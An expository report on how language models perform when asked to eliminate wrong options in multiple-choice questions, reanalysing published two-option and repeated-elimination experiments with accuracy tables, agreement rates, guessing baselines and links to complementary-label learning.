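# When language models eliminate the correct answer: process of elimination and its use in labelling

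## What it means to eliminate an option, and what counts as an error

Process of elimination is a way of answering a question by ruling out wrong answers until one remains. Students use it on multiple-choice exams, physicians to diagnose illness, and technicians to trace faults. *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposed a general theory of human choice in which a person picks one aspect at a time and drops every alternative that lacks it until only one is left. Researchers use multiple-choice tests to measure the knowledge of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can therefore ask a model to eliminate options and check the result against the answer key.

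Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) illustrate their prompts in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* with the question "Where is Chicago?" and the options "Illinois" and "The Moon". They ask a model such questions in two ways, telling it to identify either the correct answer (here "Illinois") or the incorrect answer ("The Moon"). Because exactly one option is correct, the answer to one version determines the answer to the other. A model that replies "Illinois" both times has named the same option as right and as wrong.

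In this report, process of elimination means that a language model names one or more incorrect options and the answer is what remains. Direct answering means asking the model for the correct option. The gold answer is the option that the dataset records as correct, and every other option is a distractor. A wrongful elimination is one in which the model names the correct option as incorrect. Researchers count these errors by comparing eliminated options with the gold answer, so a mistake in the dataset can cause them to count a sound elimination as wrongful.

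Either request can also call for a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. When eliminating options for a question about where a shopper puts grapes before checking out, the model might write that people do not put grapes in their mouths before paying, and then reject "mouth".

The two replies can be consistent with each other and both be wrong, as when a model selects the Moon as Chicago's location and eliminates Illinois.

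### Four procedures that share the name

The simplest elimination task is to name a single wrong option, which is how Balepur and colleagues define theirs. A correct elimination identifies the answer when there are two options, but leaves four candidates when there are five.

In elimination testing, students mark every option they believe is incorrect, and a student who is unsure marks fewer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for language models, applies this format to models and traces it to a 1956 article by Coombs, Milholland and Womer on assessing partial knowledge. The model lists the options it eliminates. Its score is the fraction of the distractors that it lists, or zero if the list includes the gold answer. On a four-option question, listing two of the three distractors scores 2/3, and adding the gold answer to that list reduces the score to zero.

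Another rule gives 1/(K−1) of a point for each distractor eliminated on a question with K options and deducts a full point for eliminating the correct answer. This is the most common rule for students, according to *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*. On a four-option question, eliminating two distractors and the correct answer scores −1/3. Under both rules, it is better to stop early than to eliminate the correct option. A weaker form of the consistency requirement from the Chicago question also applies. The option a model picks when answering directly must not appear on its list of wrong options.

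Elimination can also proceed in rounds. The model rejects one option, and the researcher removes it and asks the question again with the remaining options, until only one is left. Balepur and colleagues use a fresh prompt in each round, so the model has no record of what it rejected before. Once the correct option has been removed, later rounds cannot recover it, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note about their own stepwise method in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*.

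Their method, though, only asks the model which option is correct. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so researchers can measure how probable each of the replies A, B, C and D is. Zhu and colleagues correct these probabilities for the model's bias towards certain letters, remove the option with the lowest one, relabel the rest and repeat. *PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) discards several options at once. It computes the average score, replaces every option below it with a mask, and has the model choose among the others. Both methods use score-based elimination, which differs from the other procedures because it rejects options through a calculation outside the model, without asking the model which ones are wrong.

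With two options, score-based elimination cannot contradict direct answering. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the average is 0.5, so the method discards B, which direct answering would also have rejected. Balepur and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison for this reason. With more options, the highest score is still never below the average. So if the same scores determine the direct answer, discarding the options below the average never removes a correct answer that the model would have chosen.

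Ma and Du report what they call masking accuracy, the share of questions in which the correct option survives the first step. Final accuracy cannot exceed it, because the model cannot choose an option that has been eliminated. High masking accuracy is good evidence that a model ranks options sensibly, but it does not show how the model responds when asked to name a wrong option, which is where the contradictions can arise.

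### What guessing achieves

A model that guesses at random will still do well at some of these tasks. On a question with K options, choosing one at random gives the correct answer with probability 1/K, while eliminating one at random leaves the correct answer in place with probability (K−1)/K.

| Options (K) | Random direct choice is right | Random single elimination spares the correct option |
|---|---|---|
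| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |

Removing m of K options at random keeps the correct one with probability (K−m)/K, whether the guesser removes them together or in rounds. With four options, removing one at random in each of three rounds keeps the correct one with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as choosing one option at random.

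Raw accuracies on the two tasks are therefore not comparable when K exceeds 2. Balepur and colleagues give this warning about their own results on questions with more options, where elimination scores higher than direct answering while many options remain. With five options, random guessing succeeds 80% of the time at elimination and 20% of the time at direct answering. Suppose a model scores 85% at single elimination and 60% at direct answering on five-option questions. Its elimination score is higher, but it has gained only 5 of the 20 points between guessing and perfect accuracy on that task, compared with 40 of the 80 points in direct answering. Two-option questions avoid this problem because guessing scores 50% on both tasks.

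### Missing knowledge and failed elimination

Correcting for chance is not enough to isolate a weakness at elimination, because a model that does not know the answer will sometimes reject the correct option however well it eliminates. A wrongful elimination shows that weakness only when the model knows the answer but still rejects it when asked to name what is incorrect.

A worked example shows how much error ignorance alone produces. Suppose that a model gives four options the probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and that it is calibrated, which means that options to which it gives a probability of 0.70 turn out correct 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Direct answering picks the first option and is wrong 30% of the time. The error rate of elimination depends on how far it goes:

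| Options removed | Chance that the correct one is among them |
|---|---|
| The last | 5% |
| The last two | 15% |
| All but the first | 30% |

Each figure is the sum of the probabilities of the removed options. Once the model has removed every option except the one it considers most probable, it has in effect answered the question, so its error rate is the same as when it answers directly. None of these errors is evidence that the model is bad at eliminating options. If the same model were asked for one wrong option and named the correct one 12% of the time, its uncertainty would account for 5 of those percentage points, and the other 7 would need another explanation.

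Real models are often poorly calibrated, and their probabilities are not always available. A cruder baseline requires only the model's accuracy in direct answering, A. The model could always eliminate by finding its direct answer and then naming one of the other K−1 options at random. The correct option is among those others with probability 1−A, and the random pick then hits it with probability 1/(K−1), so this strategy wrongly eliminates the correct option at a rate of (1−A)/(K−1). A model that does worse is failing to use knowledge that it shows in direct answering. The invented model above, with 60% in direct answering on five options, should eliminate wrongly no more than 10% of the time. Its actual rate is 15%, so it is weak at elimination even though its raw score is higher there than in direct answering. With two options the baseline is 1−A, so a model that is less accurate at elimination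 than at direct answering, beyond sampling noise, is failing at elimination.

If a model picks a distractor when answering a question directly and also rejects the correct option when eliminating, missing knowledge is enough to explain both errors. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation if the model picks the correct option directly but then names it as incorrect, though random variation between runs can occasionally cause this.

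Rejecting a wrong option is not always easier than choosing the right one. A person can rule out the Moon as the location of Chicago without knowing which state the city is in. But when the question is "What is 2+2*2?" and the options are 4 and 6, Balepur and colleagues point out that it is very hard to explain why 4 is wrong without first working out that the result is 6. Elimination then means answering the question directly and adding a step, which can introduce another error. They kept to commonsense and science questions partly to avoid such cases.

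### What a correct rejection is worth

Knowing that an option is wrong is useful even when nobody knows which option is right. In machine learning, an ordinary label for a multiple-choice item identifies the correct option, while a complementary label identifies one incorrect option. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced complementary labels as a basis for training classifiers. With two options, as in the Chicago question, both labels carry the same information. With K options, where K is more than two, a complementary label is weaker because it leaves K−1 candidates. Complementary labels are attractive because they take less effort to collect. Ishida and colleagues suggest picking one class at random and asking a worker whether the item belongs to it, instead of having the worker search a long list for the right one.

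*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems whose answers no single person can check. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't cardiovascular. Each option is assigned its own specialist, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether their option is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the result is an ordinary label, and if they say no, it is a complementary one. Yin and colleagues can estimate an AI system's accuracy without an answer key if they have enough of these rejections and the rejections are correct.

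Their specialists are human. An obvious next step would be to replace them with a model judge, a language model that assesses answers, but this is an inference from their work, not a result in it. Three rates would then measure wrongful elimination. The false-rejection rate, β, is how often a judge answers "no" when asked whether the correct option is correct. The false-acceptance rate, α, is how often it answers "yes" when asked the same about an incorrect option. The label error rate, ε, is the share of the resulting complementary labels that name the correct option.

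These rates can differ widely. Suppose the calibrated model from the worked example is the judge. It is shown one randomly drawn option per question and rejects every option except the one it rates most probable. It rejects the correct option 30% of the time when that option is drawn, so β is 0.30. But most of the options it rejects are distractors, and the correct one makes up only 10% of its rejections, the average of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. A judge that gets 30% of its direct answers wrong could therefore supply complementary labels that are 90% correct, if its rejections follow its probabilities in this way.

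## Two-option experiments comparing elimination with direct answering

Balepur and colleagues posted the first version of their study in November 2023, and it appeared in the *Findings of ACL*, a series of computational linguistics proceedings, in August 2024. Developers have since replaced the seven models they tested, so the accuracies they reported are now historical. OpenAI will shut down even gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a later version of the GPT-3.5 they used, on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecation notice*. Their two-option design is still useful because it removes the difference in guessing rates that makes elimination and direct answering hard to compare when there are more options.

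### Making the two tasks comparable

Balepur and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from each of four datasets and randomly deleted each question's distractors until only one remained beside the correct option. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, Social IQa covers social situations, and ARC and OpenBookQA cover science. A question about where someone would keep their nylon leggings, for example, might then have only the options "rope" and "drawer".

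In the first version of their paper, Balepur and colleagues explain that they chose two options to compare the strategies fairly. With two options, both tasks require the same decision and have the same guessing rate. On a five-option question, a model asked for a wrong option can pick the most absurd of four, while a model answering directly must find the one correct option. With two options, each task has exactly one acceptable reply. A single elimination also settles the question, so there are no later rounds for an early mistake to affect.

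Using two options makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the case where people find elimination most useful, which is when they can rule something out without knowing the answer. The design therefore tests only whether a model can name a wrong option as reliably as a right one. Balepur and colleagues examined whether elimination would help on a full question in a separate test with repeated elimination.

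Each prompt began with an instruction to identify either the correct or the incorrect answer, followed by ten worked examples in shuffled order. The right reply was A in five of them and B in the other five. Each example gave the letter of the reply, preceded by a short rationale in the chain-of-thought prompts. One example asks where excitement would not be allowed, with the options "hockey game" and "library". The rationale for direct answering is that libraries have rules to keep them quiet, and for elimination it is that hockey games have many excited fans.

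One PhD student wrote these rationales by hand and a second checked them. They made each rationale discuss only one option to prevent replies such as "the answer is A, so the incorrect answer is B". Such a reply doesn't explain why B is wrong, but it is a valid way to eliminate B. The chain-of-thought results therefore measure how well a model argues against an option, not how well it would eliminate if its examples let it solve the question first.

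Some of the examples are also flawed. In one elimination example for OpenBookQA, the rationale explains why a horse following its rider's commands is not instinctive behaviour, then concludes that this is "the correct answer". This error could lower elimination accuracy on OpenBookQA with chain of thought, but it cannot explain the same pattern on the other three datasets. Some distractors are less fitting than the correct option but not clearly false. In a Social IQa example, the rejected option is that a hostage-taker will serve a ten-year sentence, and the only reason given is that the punishment could be longer or shorter.

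Balepur and colleagues tested only prompts with examples and used one wording for each instruction. They acknowledge that accuracy could vary with the number of examples and with the rationales. *StateSwap* (2026), which also asks models for either correct or wrong options, uses two wordings for each request and counts different answers to them as an error. Comparing wordings in this way would help show whether models have difficulty with elimination in general or with a particular phrase.

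The models were GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) and three sizes each of LLaMA-2 and Falcon. Sizes such as 7B or 180B give the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, in billions. The LLaMA-2 and Falcon models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The largest Falcon ran in a compressed form because of limited hardware. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some random variation between runs.

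### Accuracy

The table gives the percentage accuracy of direct answering first, then that of elimination. A dagger marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

| Model | Chain of thought | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | ARC | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | no | 81.6 / 32.0 | 76.2 / 44.0 | 77.0 / 47.8 | 79.0 / 39.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | yes | 86.2 / 45.8 | 75.8 / 54.8 | 78.7 / 49.4 | 85.1 / 59.4 |
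| LLaMA-2 13B | no | 85.8 / 26.6 | 77.2 / 40.8 | 81.6 / 26.6 | 81.8 / 27.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | yes | 86.8 / 42.1 | 80.6 / 57.8 | 83.2 / 57.9 | 85.7 / 52.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | no | 93.0 / 84.6 | 87.6 / 81.4 | 93.0 / 74.4 | 93.8 / 67.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | yes | 91.6 / 80.8 | 85.3 / 79.6 | 93.8 / 87.8 | 92.4 / 82.4 |
| Falcon 7B | no | 51.6 / 47.2† | 51.8 / 50.0† | 54.4 / 47.0 | 52.3 / 48.3† |
| Falcon 7B | yes | 69.0 / 46.6 | 65.1 / 48.3 | 54.6 / 42.2 | 63.2 / 45.3 |
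| Falcon 40B | no | 89.2 / 74.0 | 80.8 / 71.8 | 83.6 / 65.6 | 84.8 / 74.7 |
| Falcon 40B | yes | 87.6 / 53.2 | 82.0 / 62.9 | 81.4 / 54.6 | 86.9 / 68.5 |
| Falcon 180B | no | 92.4 / 91.2† | 85.8 / 80.2 | 93.8 / 87.4 | 92.4 / 88.8† |
| Falcon 180B | yes | 92.6 / 78.6 | 84.2 / 71.7 | 91.2 / 82.2 | 93.2 / 81.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 89.0 / 77.8 | 83.8 / 82.0† | 91.4 / 85.6 | 89.2 / 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 93.7 / 85.3 | 86.5 / 74.8 | 94.8 / 85.5 | 91.1 / 85.3 |

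Direct answering scored higher than elimination in all 56 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA with chain of thought, GPT-3.5 answered 93.7% of questions correctly and eliminated correctly on 85.3%. If it had rejected the option it didn't choose when answering directly, it would have eliminated wrongly on 6.3% of questions, less than half the actual rate of 14.7%.

Falcon 180B has the smallest gap, 92.4% against 91.2% on CommonsenseQA without chain of thought, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.49). Six of the 56 differences are not statistically significant, all of them without chain of thought. Three of the six are for Falcon 7B, which scored close to chance on both tasks, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

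The accuracies come from a single run of each model, so the table doesn't show how much they would vary between runs. The published p-values match a test that treats the two sets of replies as separate samples, even though both sets answer the same questions. A paired test would be more suitable. It uses only the questions that one strategy gets right and the other gets wrong. For Falcon 180B on OpenBookQA without chain of thought, there are about 52 such questions, and direct answering gets roughly 18 more of them right than elimination does. That gives a p-value of about 0.02, compared with the published 0.051. The other five differences remain insignificant under the paired test.

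The 56 comparisons are also not independent evidence, because all seven models answered the same questions after similar examples. If the prompts made elimination unusually hard, they did so for every model. The results all go in the same direction, which rules out bad luck in sampling as the general explanation, but not a fault in the prompts.

Chain of thought helped direct answering more reliably than it helped elimination. It raised direct accuracy in 20 of the table's 28 cases, but elimination accuracy in only 12. Ten of those 12 cases were LLaMA-2 models and the other two were GPT-3.5. It lowered elimination accuracy in every Falcon case. The largest drop was for Falcon 40B on CommonsenseQA, from 74.0% to 53.2%, barely better than guessing. Reasoning before rejecting an option therefore doesn't always help a model reject the right one, at least when its examples discourage it from working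 out the answer first.

### Scores below 50%

On CommonsenseQA without chain of thought, LLaMA-2 13B scored 85.8% in direct answering and 26.6% at elimination, below the 50% expected from guessing. It eliminated the correct option on 73.4% of the questions, so its eliminations would be right that often if read as direct answers. It could not have chosen the correct option so consistently without information about which option was correct.

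The most likely explanation is that the model was mostly answering the ordinary question. Balepur and colleagues likewise suggest that the smaller models completely misunderstood the task, despite the ten examples. Eighteen of the 56 elimination scores are below 50%, all from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Guessing could have produced the eight scores closest to 50%, but the other ten are lower than guessing would plausibly give on 500 questions.

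Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) had earlier found the same pattern with other models in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*. They rewrote the instructions of nine datasets to ask for the opposite, for example "the incorrect answer" to a question, and tested GPT-3 and other models on 300 items from each dataset. Larger models scored higher on the original instructions and lower on the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed around 50%. A model would average about 50% if it gave the same reply to both instructions, because it would get each item right under one and wrong under the other.

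Calculated from the table, the same average is 54% to 59% across the four datasets for LLaMA-2 13B without chain of thought, only a little above what identical replies would produce. For GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, it is 81% to 90%. Both models fail at elimination more often than at direct answering, but GPT-3.5 clearly distinguishes the two requests on most questions.

A rough estimate shows how often LLaMA-2 13B would have to miss the word "incorrect" to score 26.6%. Let *d* be its accuracy in direct answering and *e* its accuracy at elimination. Suppose that on a share *s* of questions it replies as if someone had asked for the correct option, and that on the rest it eliminates as accurately as it answers directly. Then

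*e* = (1 − *s*)*d* + *s*(1 − *d*), and so *s* = (*d* − *e*) / (2*d* − 1).

With *d* = 0.858 and *e* = 0.266, *s* is about 0.83, so on these assumptions the model followed the elimination instruction on only about one question in six. The true process may be more complicated, since a model could also follow the instruction and reason badly, but random error alone would not push its score so far below 50%.

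### Model size

Balepur and colleagues conclude that the gap between the strategies narrows as models get larger. The largest LLaMA-2 and Falcon models do generally have smaller gaps than the smallest, but the middle-sized model has the widest gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of two model families, four datasets and two kinds of prompt.

Without chain of thought, LLaMA-2's direct accuracy rose on all four datasets from 7B to 13B, while its elimination accuracy fell on all four. Elimination accuracy fell by 21 points on ARC and 12 on OpenBookQA, but the drops on the other two were small enough to be noise. At 70B, it jumped to between 67.7% and 84.6%.

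Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They built a dataset of negated two-option questions, such as "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage". They took some questions from OpenBookQA, and one way they negated questions was to add the instruction "choose the wrong answer". They divided the task into two abilities, answering the original question and telling it apart from its negated version. In the GPT-3 models they analysed, the first ability improved gradually with model size, while the second stayed low up to a certain size and then rose quickly.

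Before that point, a better model does worse on negated questions, because it finds the ordinary answer more often and gives it regardless of the negation. After that point, the same knowledge helps, so accuracy on negated questions can fall and then rise as models grow. Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger prompts moved the turning point to smaller models. The LLaMA-2 results partly agree with this, since the 7B and 13B models both eliminated more accurately with chain of thought on every dataset. Falcon 40B fits less well, because chain of thought removed much of its elimination accuracy.

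Results from three model sizes in each of two families are weak evidence of a trend. Balepur and colleagues did not test GPT-4, the most capable model available at the time, because of limited resources. They said that a smaller gap for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 would support the idea that more capable models are better at elimination. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues still reported that models have trouble identifying incorrect options directly. *Check The Scoreboard* covers 31 newer models but uses a different form of elimination.

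### Agreement between the two strategies

Balepur and colleagues measured how often the two strategies lead to the same answer, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model fails at both tasks on the same questions. The strategies agree on a question when the option the model picks directly is also the one left after elimination. Because a model at temperature 0.3 can give different answers between runs, they also repeated each strategy and measured how often it agreed with itself, which they call self-consistency.

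For every model and dataset, repeated direct answers agreed with each other more often than direct answering agreed with elimination. On CommonsenseQA with chain of thought, GPT-3.5 gave the same direct answer in 97.6% of repeats and the same elimination in 93.3%, but the two strategies agreed on only 86.0% of questions. If elimination were a noisier way of expressing the same preferences, the agreement between strategies should lie between the two self-consistency rates. It was lower than both in every case except LLaMA-2 70B on CommonsenseQA without chain of thought, where elimination agreed with itself on only 83.3% of questions and with direct answering on 86.0%. In that case, instability in elimination could account for much of the disagreement.

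The observed agreement can also be compared with the agreement expected if the two strategies' errors were independent. With two options, the strategies agree when both are right or both are wrong, which under independence has probability *de* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*). Balepur and colleagues do not report this figure, so it is calculated here from their published accuracies and shown in the last column below. All rows are for CommonsenseQA, in per cent.

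| Model | Chain of thought | Direct answering agrees with itself | Elimination agrees with itself | The two agree | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | no | 92.6 | 74.4 | 25.3 | 33 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | no | 97.3 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 80 |
| Falcon 7B | yes | 81.8 | 85.0 | 25.6 | 49 |
| Falcon 180B | no | 97.6 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 97.6 | 93.3 | 86.0 | 81 |

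GPT-3.5's answers on the two tasks agreed somewhat more often than they would if its errors were unrelated. Some overlap in errors would be expected if some questions are too hard for the model or have a faulty gold answer. The same holds for the largest LLaMA-2 and Falcon models.

LLaMA-2 13B's direct and elimination answers agreed 25.3% of the time, less than the roughly 33% that unrelated errors would predict. Its eliminations failed especially often on questions that it answered correctly when asked directly, as would happen if it answered the ordinary question both times. The earlier estimate that the model misses the word "incorrect" 83% of the time predicts an agreement of about 22%, after accounting for its self-consistency in direct answering, which is closer to the observed rate.

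Falcon 7B with chain of thought named the same option as correct and as incorrect on 74.4% of questions. Its direct and elimination answers agreed on the other 25.6%, whereas guessing would produce agreement about half the time. Its elimination score of 46.6% is close to chance, so accuracy alone would misleadingly suggest that it was guessing. The model may have answered the ordinary question when asked to eliminate, or it may have favoured one letter regardless of the request. These totals cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

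Together, the accuracies and the agreement rate also determine how many questions the model got right under only one of the strategies. The share on which both strategies succeed is half of (agreement + *d* + *e* − 1), and the other shares follow by subtraction. This assumes that the published rates describe the same replies. The results for CommonsenseQA, again in per cent and calculated from the published rates, are:

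| Model | Chain of thought | Both right | Both wrong | Only direct answering right | Only elimination right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | no | 18.8 | 6.4 | 67.0 | 7.8 |
| Falcon 180B | no | 87.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 82.5 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

GPT-3.5 eliminated the correct option on 14.7% of questions. On 11.2% of all questions, it did so despite picking that option when asked directly. About three quarters of its wrong eliminations were therefore on questions it could answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share was 70% on Social IQa, 82% on ARC and 83% on OpenBookQA, so missing knowledge cannot be the main cause of these errors.

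Some questions will be answered correctly by only one strategy because of chance variation between runs, since GPT-3.5 changed its elimination in 6.7% of repeats on CommonsenseQA. If the two strategies were equally good and differed only by chance, elimination alone would be right about as often as direct answering alone. For Falcon 180B without chain of thought, the two rates are nearly equal, at 3.7% and 4.9%. But for GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, direct answering alone was right four times as often as elimination alone.

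## Questions with more than two options: removing options in turn and listing all the wrong ones

With four or five options, a model answering by elimination must either reject options one at a time until one remains or list all the wrong ones at once. Either way, it has more chances to discard the correct option than with two. Balepur and colleagues tested repeated rejection as a follow-up to their two-option experiments. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models for the full list of wrong options.

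### Removing one option at a time

Balepur and colleagues suspected that a model that fails with two options would accumulate errors on questions with more. To test this, they had the three LLaMA-2 models eliminate options in rounds on five-option questions from CommonsenseQA and four-option questions from ARC. At every stage they also asked the model to choose the correct answer from the remaining options, so their results cover every mixture of the two strategies, from answering at once to eliminating until one option is left.

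For CommonsenseQA, the table gives direct-answering accuracy with all five options, then the percentage of questions that still include the correct option after each removal.

| Model | Chain of thought | Direct answering | After 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | no | 53.0 | 59.4 | 36.2 | 22.4 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | yes | 66.4 | 68.0 | 48.6 | 34.8 | 19.4 |
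| LLaMA-2 13B | no | 64.6 | 45.6 | 23.0 | 12.8 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | yes | 69.0 | 78.2 | 52.6 | 37.6 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | no | 81.4 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | yes | 78.2 | 94.0 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 59.8 |
| Random choice | | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The same figures for ARC, where three removals leave one option:

| Model | Chain of thought | Direct answering | After 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 |
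|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | no | 52.6 | 57.2 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | yes | 59.6 | 64.2 | 38.0 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | no | 64.2 | 45.8 | 23.8 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | yes | 66.4 | 63.4 | 39.2 | 22.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | no | 83.4 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 62.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | yes | 81.4 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| Random choice | | 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 |

The last column of each table gives the accuracy of using elimination to reach a final answer. Guessing would score the same on this as on direct answering, so the two accuracies are comparable. On CommonsenseQA without chain of thought, LLaMA-2 70B gets 63.6% of questions right by elimination and 81.4% by answering directly. After one removal, the correct answer is still among the options 94.2% of the time, compared with 80% if the removal were random. A single elimination therefore covers 71% of the distance between guessing and perfect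 accuracy, while a direct answer covers 77%.

These survival figures treat the published elimination accuracy as the percentage of all questions that still include the correct option after the removals so far. Balepur and colleagues describe it as conditional, counting only questions on which the correct option is still present, but the numbers fit the first reading. For LLaMA-2 70B without chain of thought, removing one option and then answering directly gives the right answer on 78.2% of all CommonsenseQA questions. Where the correct option is still present, the model picks it 83.0% of the time. The correct option must therefore be present on 78.2/83.0 = 94.2% of questions, which is exactly the published elimination figure for the previous step. The same division reproduces the other figures, either exactly or to within about 1.5 percentage points.

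The conditional reading also leads to a contradiction. Under it, the correct option would survive three removals on 0.942 × 0.902 × 0.788 = 67.0% of questions, but the model then answers 70.6% of all questions correctly.

Without chain of thought, the two smaller models do much worse than random removal. After four removals, the correct option remains on 8.4% of CommonsenseQA questions for the 7B model and 5.6% for the 13B model, compared with 20% for random removal. With chain of thought, both models are close to 20%.

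As in the two-option experiments, scores this far below chance suggest that the models were often answering the ordinary question. The earlier estimate of *s*, the share of questions on which this happens, extends to *K* options. Let *A* be accuracy in direct answering and *w* the rate at which the model eliminates the correct option in one round. If the model rejects a random option other than its direct answer on all the remaining questions, then

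*w* = *sA* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1).

In the first round on CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-2 13B has *w* = 0.544 and *A* = 0.646, which gives *s* ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.83 from the two-option results. On ARC the corresponding estimates are 0.81 and 0.87. A simple model of misreading thus accounts for the results in both formats with nearly the same value of *s*, although this doesn't prove that misreading is the only fault.

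### How the risk changes from round to round

LLaMA-2 70B mostly follows the instruction, so its errors are better evidence about elimination itself. On CommonsenseQA without chain of thought, the correct option remains on 94.2% of questions after the first round and 90.2% after the second, so the second round removes it from 1 − 90.2/94.2 = 4.2% of the questions that still had it.

The table compares these risks with two baselines, random removal and the earlier baseline from direct accuracy, (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Here *A* is accuracy in direct answering at the same stage, on questions where the correct option is still present.

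| Options on offer | Correct option eliminated | Random removal | Baseline from direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 25% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 33% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 50% | 10.4% |

When five or four options remain, the model rejects the correct one about as often as its direct accuracy would predict, and the differences are small enough to be sampling noise on about 500 questions. When three or two remain, it rejects the correct one almost twice as often as predicted. In these rounds it fails to use knowledge that it shows when answering directly.

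Some of the same weakness may be present in the early rounds but harder to see. When many options remain, a model that can rank them should beat the baseline, because it can reject the least plausible distractor instead of a random one. LLaMA-2 70B does not clearly beat the baseline.

Errors accumulating over the rounds explain only part of the loss. If the risk of removing the correct option had stayed at the first round's 5.8% in all four rounds, that option would have survived on 0.942⁴ = 78.7% of questions, but it survived on only 63.6%. The later rounds are harder, presumably because the model has already removed the most obvious wrong options and must now tell the correct one from the most plausible wrong ones.

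The last round is a two-option question, and its error rates are close to those in the two-option experiments. On ARC without chain of thought, LLaMA-2 70B eliminated the correct option in 25.0% of final rounds and on 25.6% of two-option questions. With chain of thought, the rates were 12.4% and 12.2%. On CommonsenseQA, the error rate was somewhat higher in the final round than in the two-option experiments, at 19.3% against 15.4% without chain of thought and 21.3% against 19.2% with it. The two-option experiments deleted distractors at random, whereas the distractor in the final round is one the model has already kept several times. Direct answering on CommonsenseQA without chain of thought was also less accurate in the final round, at 89.6% compared with 93.0%.

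Eliminating options one at a time eventually leaves two, so the two-option task does arise in practice. The model is no better at it then than when it starts with two options. This agreement answers the possible objection that the two-option design is artificial.

Removing options lowered accuracy even when the model stopped before the riskiest rounds and chose among those left. In all 12 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, each further removal before the final choice reduced accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-2 70B without chain of thought fell from 81.4% with no removals to 78.2% after one, 77.8% after two and 70.6% after three.

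Removing the first option raised the model's direct accuracy from 81.4% to 83.0% on questions where the correct option survived, but it eliminated the correct option on 5.8% of all questions, making them impossible to answer. At that accuracy, the removal would have raised overall accuracy only if it had eliminated the correct option on fewer than 1.9% of questions. Even the small rise may not come from having fewer options, since the questions that drop out are probably harder than average.

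This evidence comes from one family of models released in 2023. Balepur and colleagues suggest returning to repeated elimination if later models become about as good at elimination as at direct answering. A model would also have to eliminate well in the final rounds, when few options remain. Its best single-elimination score comes from a full set of options, so it is a poor guide to the risk of removing the correct answer in those rounds.

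### When one wrong answer decides others

Elimination is one case of a more general procedure in which a system uses earlier answers to avoid asking later questions. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) analyses this procedure for yes/no questions but does not cover multiple-choice elimination, so its results apply to elimination only by analogy.

Their main example is a set of citation records, some of which describe the same paper. If a language model labels records A and B as a match, and B and C as a match, the system infers that A and C match and skips that question. But if all three match and the model wrongly labels B and C as different, the system infers that A and C also differ, so one wrong answer produces two wrong decisions. The output is still logically consistent and shows no sign of the error. An elimination procedure has the same defect, because it always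 finishes with exactly one option, even if it has removed the correct one.

How far an error spreads depends on the order of the questions. Gui and Shen ran a simulation with 100 records of the same paper and 10% of answers wrong. The system wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs when it first compared one record with all the others, and 45.8% when the order was random.

Gui and Shen also used real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that was wrong on 6.6% of 62,423 pairs. Each wrong answer led to an average of 2.31 wrong pairs when the comparisons were in a random order and 1.23 when one record came first. Comparing the most similar records first reduced the average to 0.85, because the model made fewer mistakes on the comparisons that mattered most in that order. When they kept the number of errors the same but scattered them at random, that figure rose to 3.48. The overall error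 rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many wrong pairs will result. Similarly, the average risk per round for LLaMA-2 70B doesn't show that its errors are concentrated in the final rounds.

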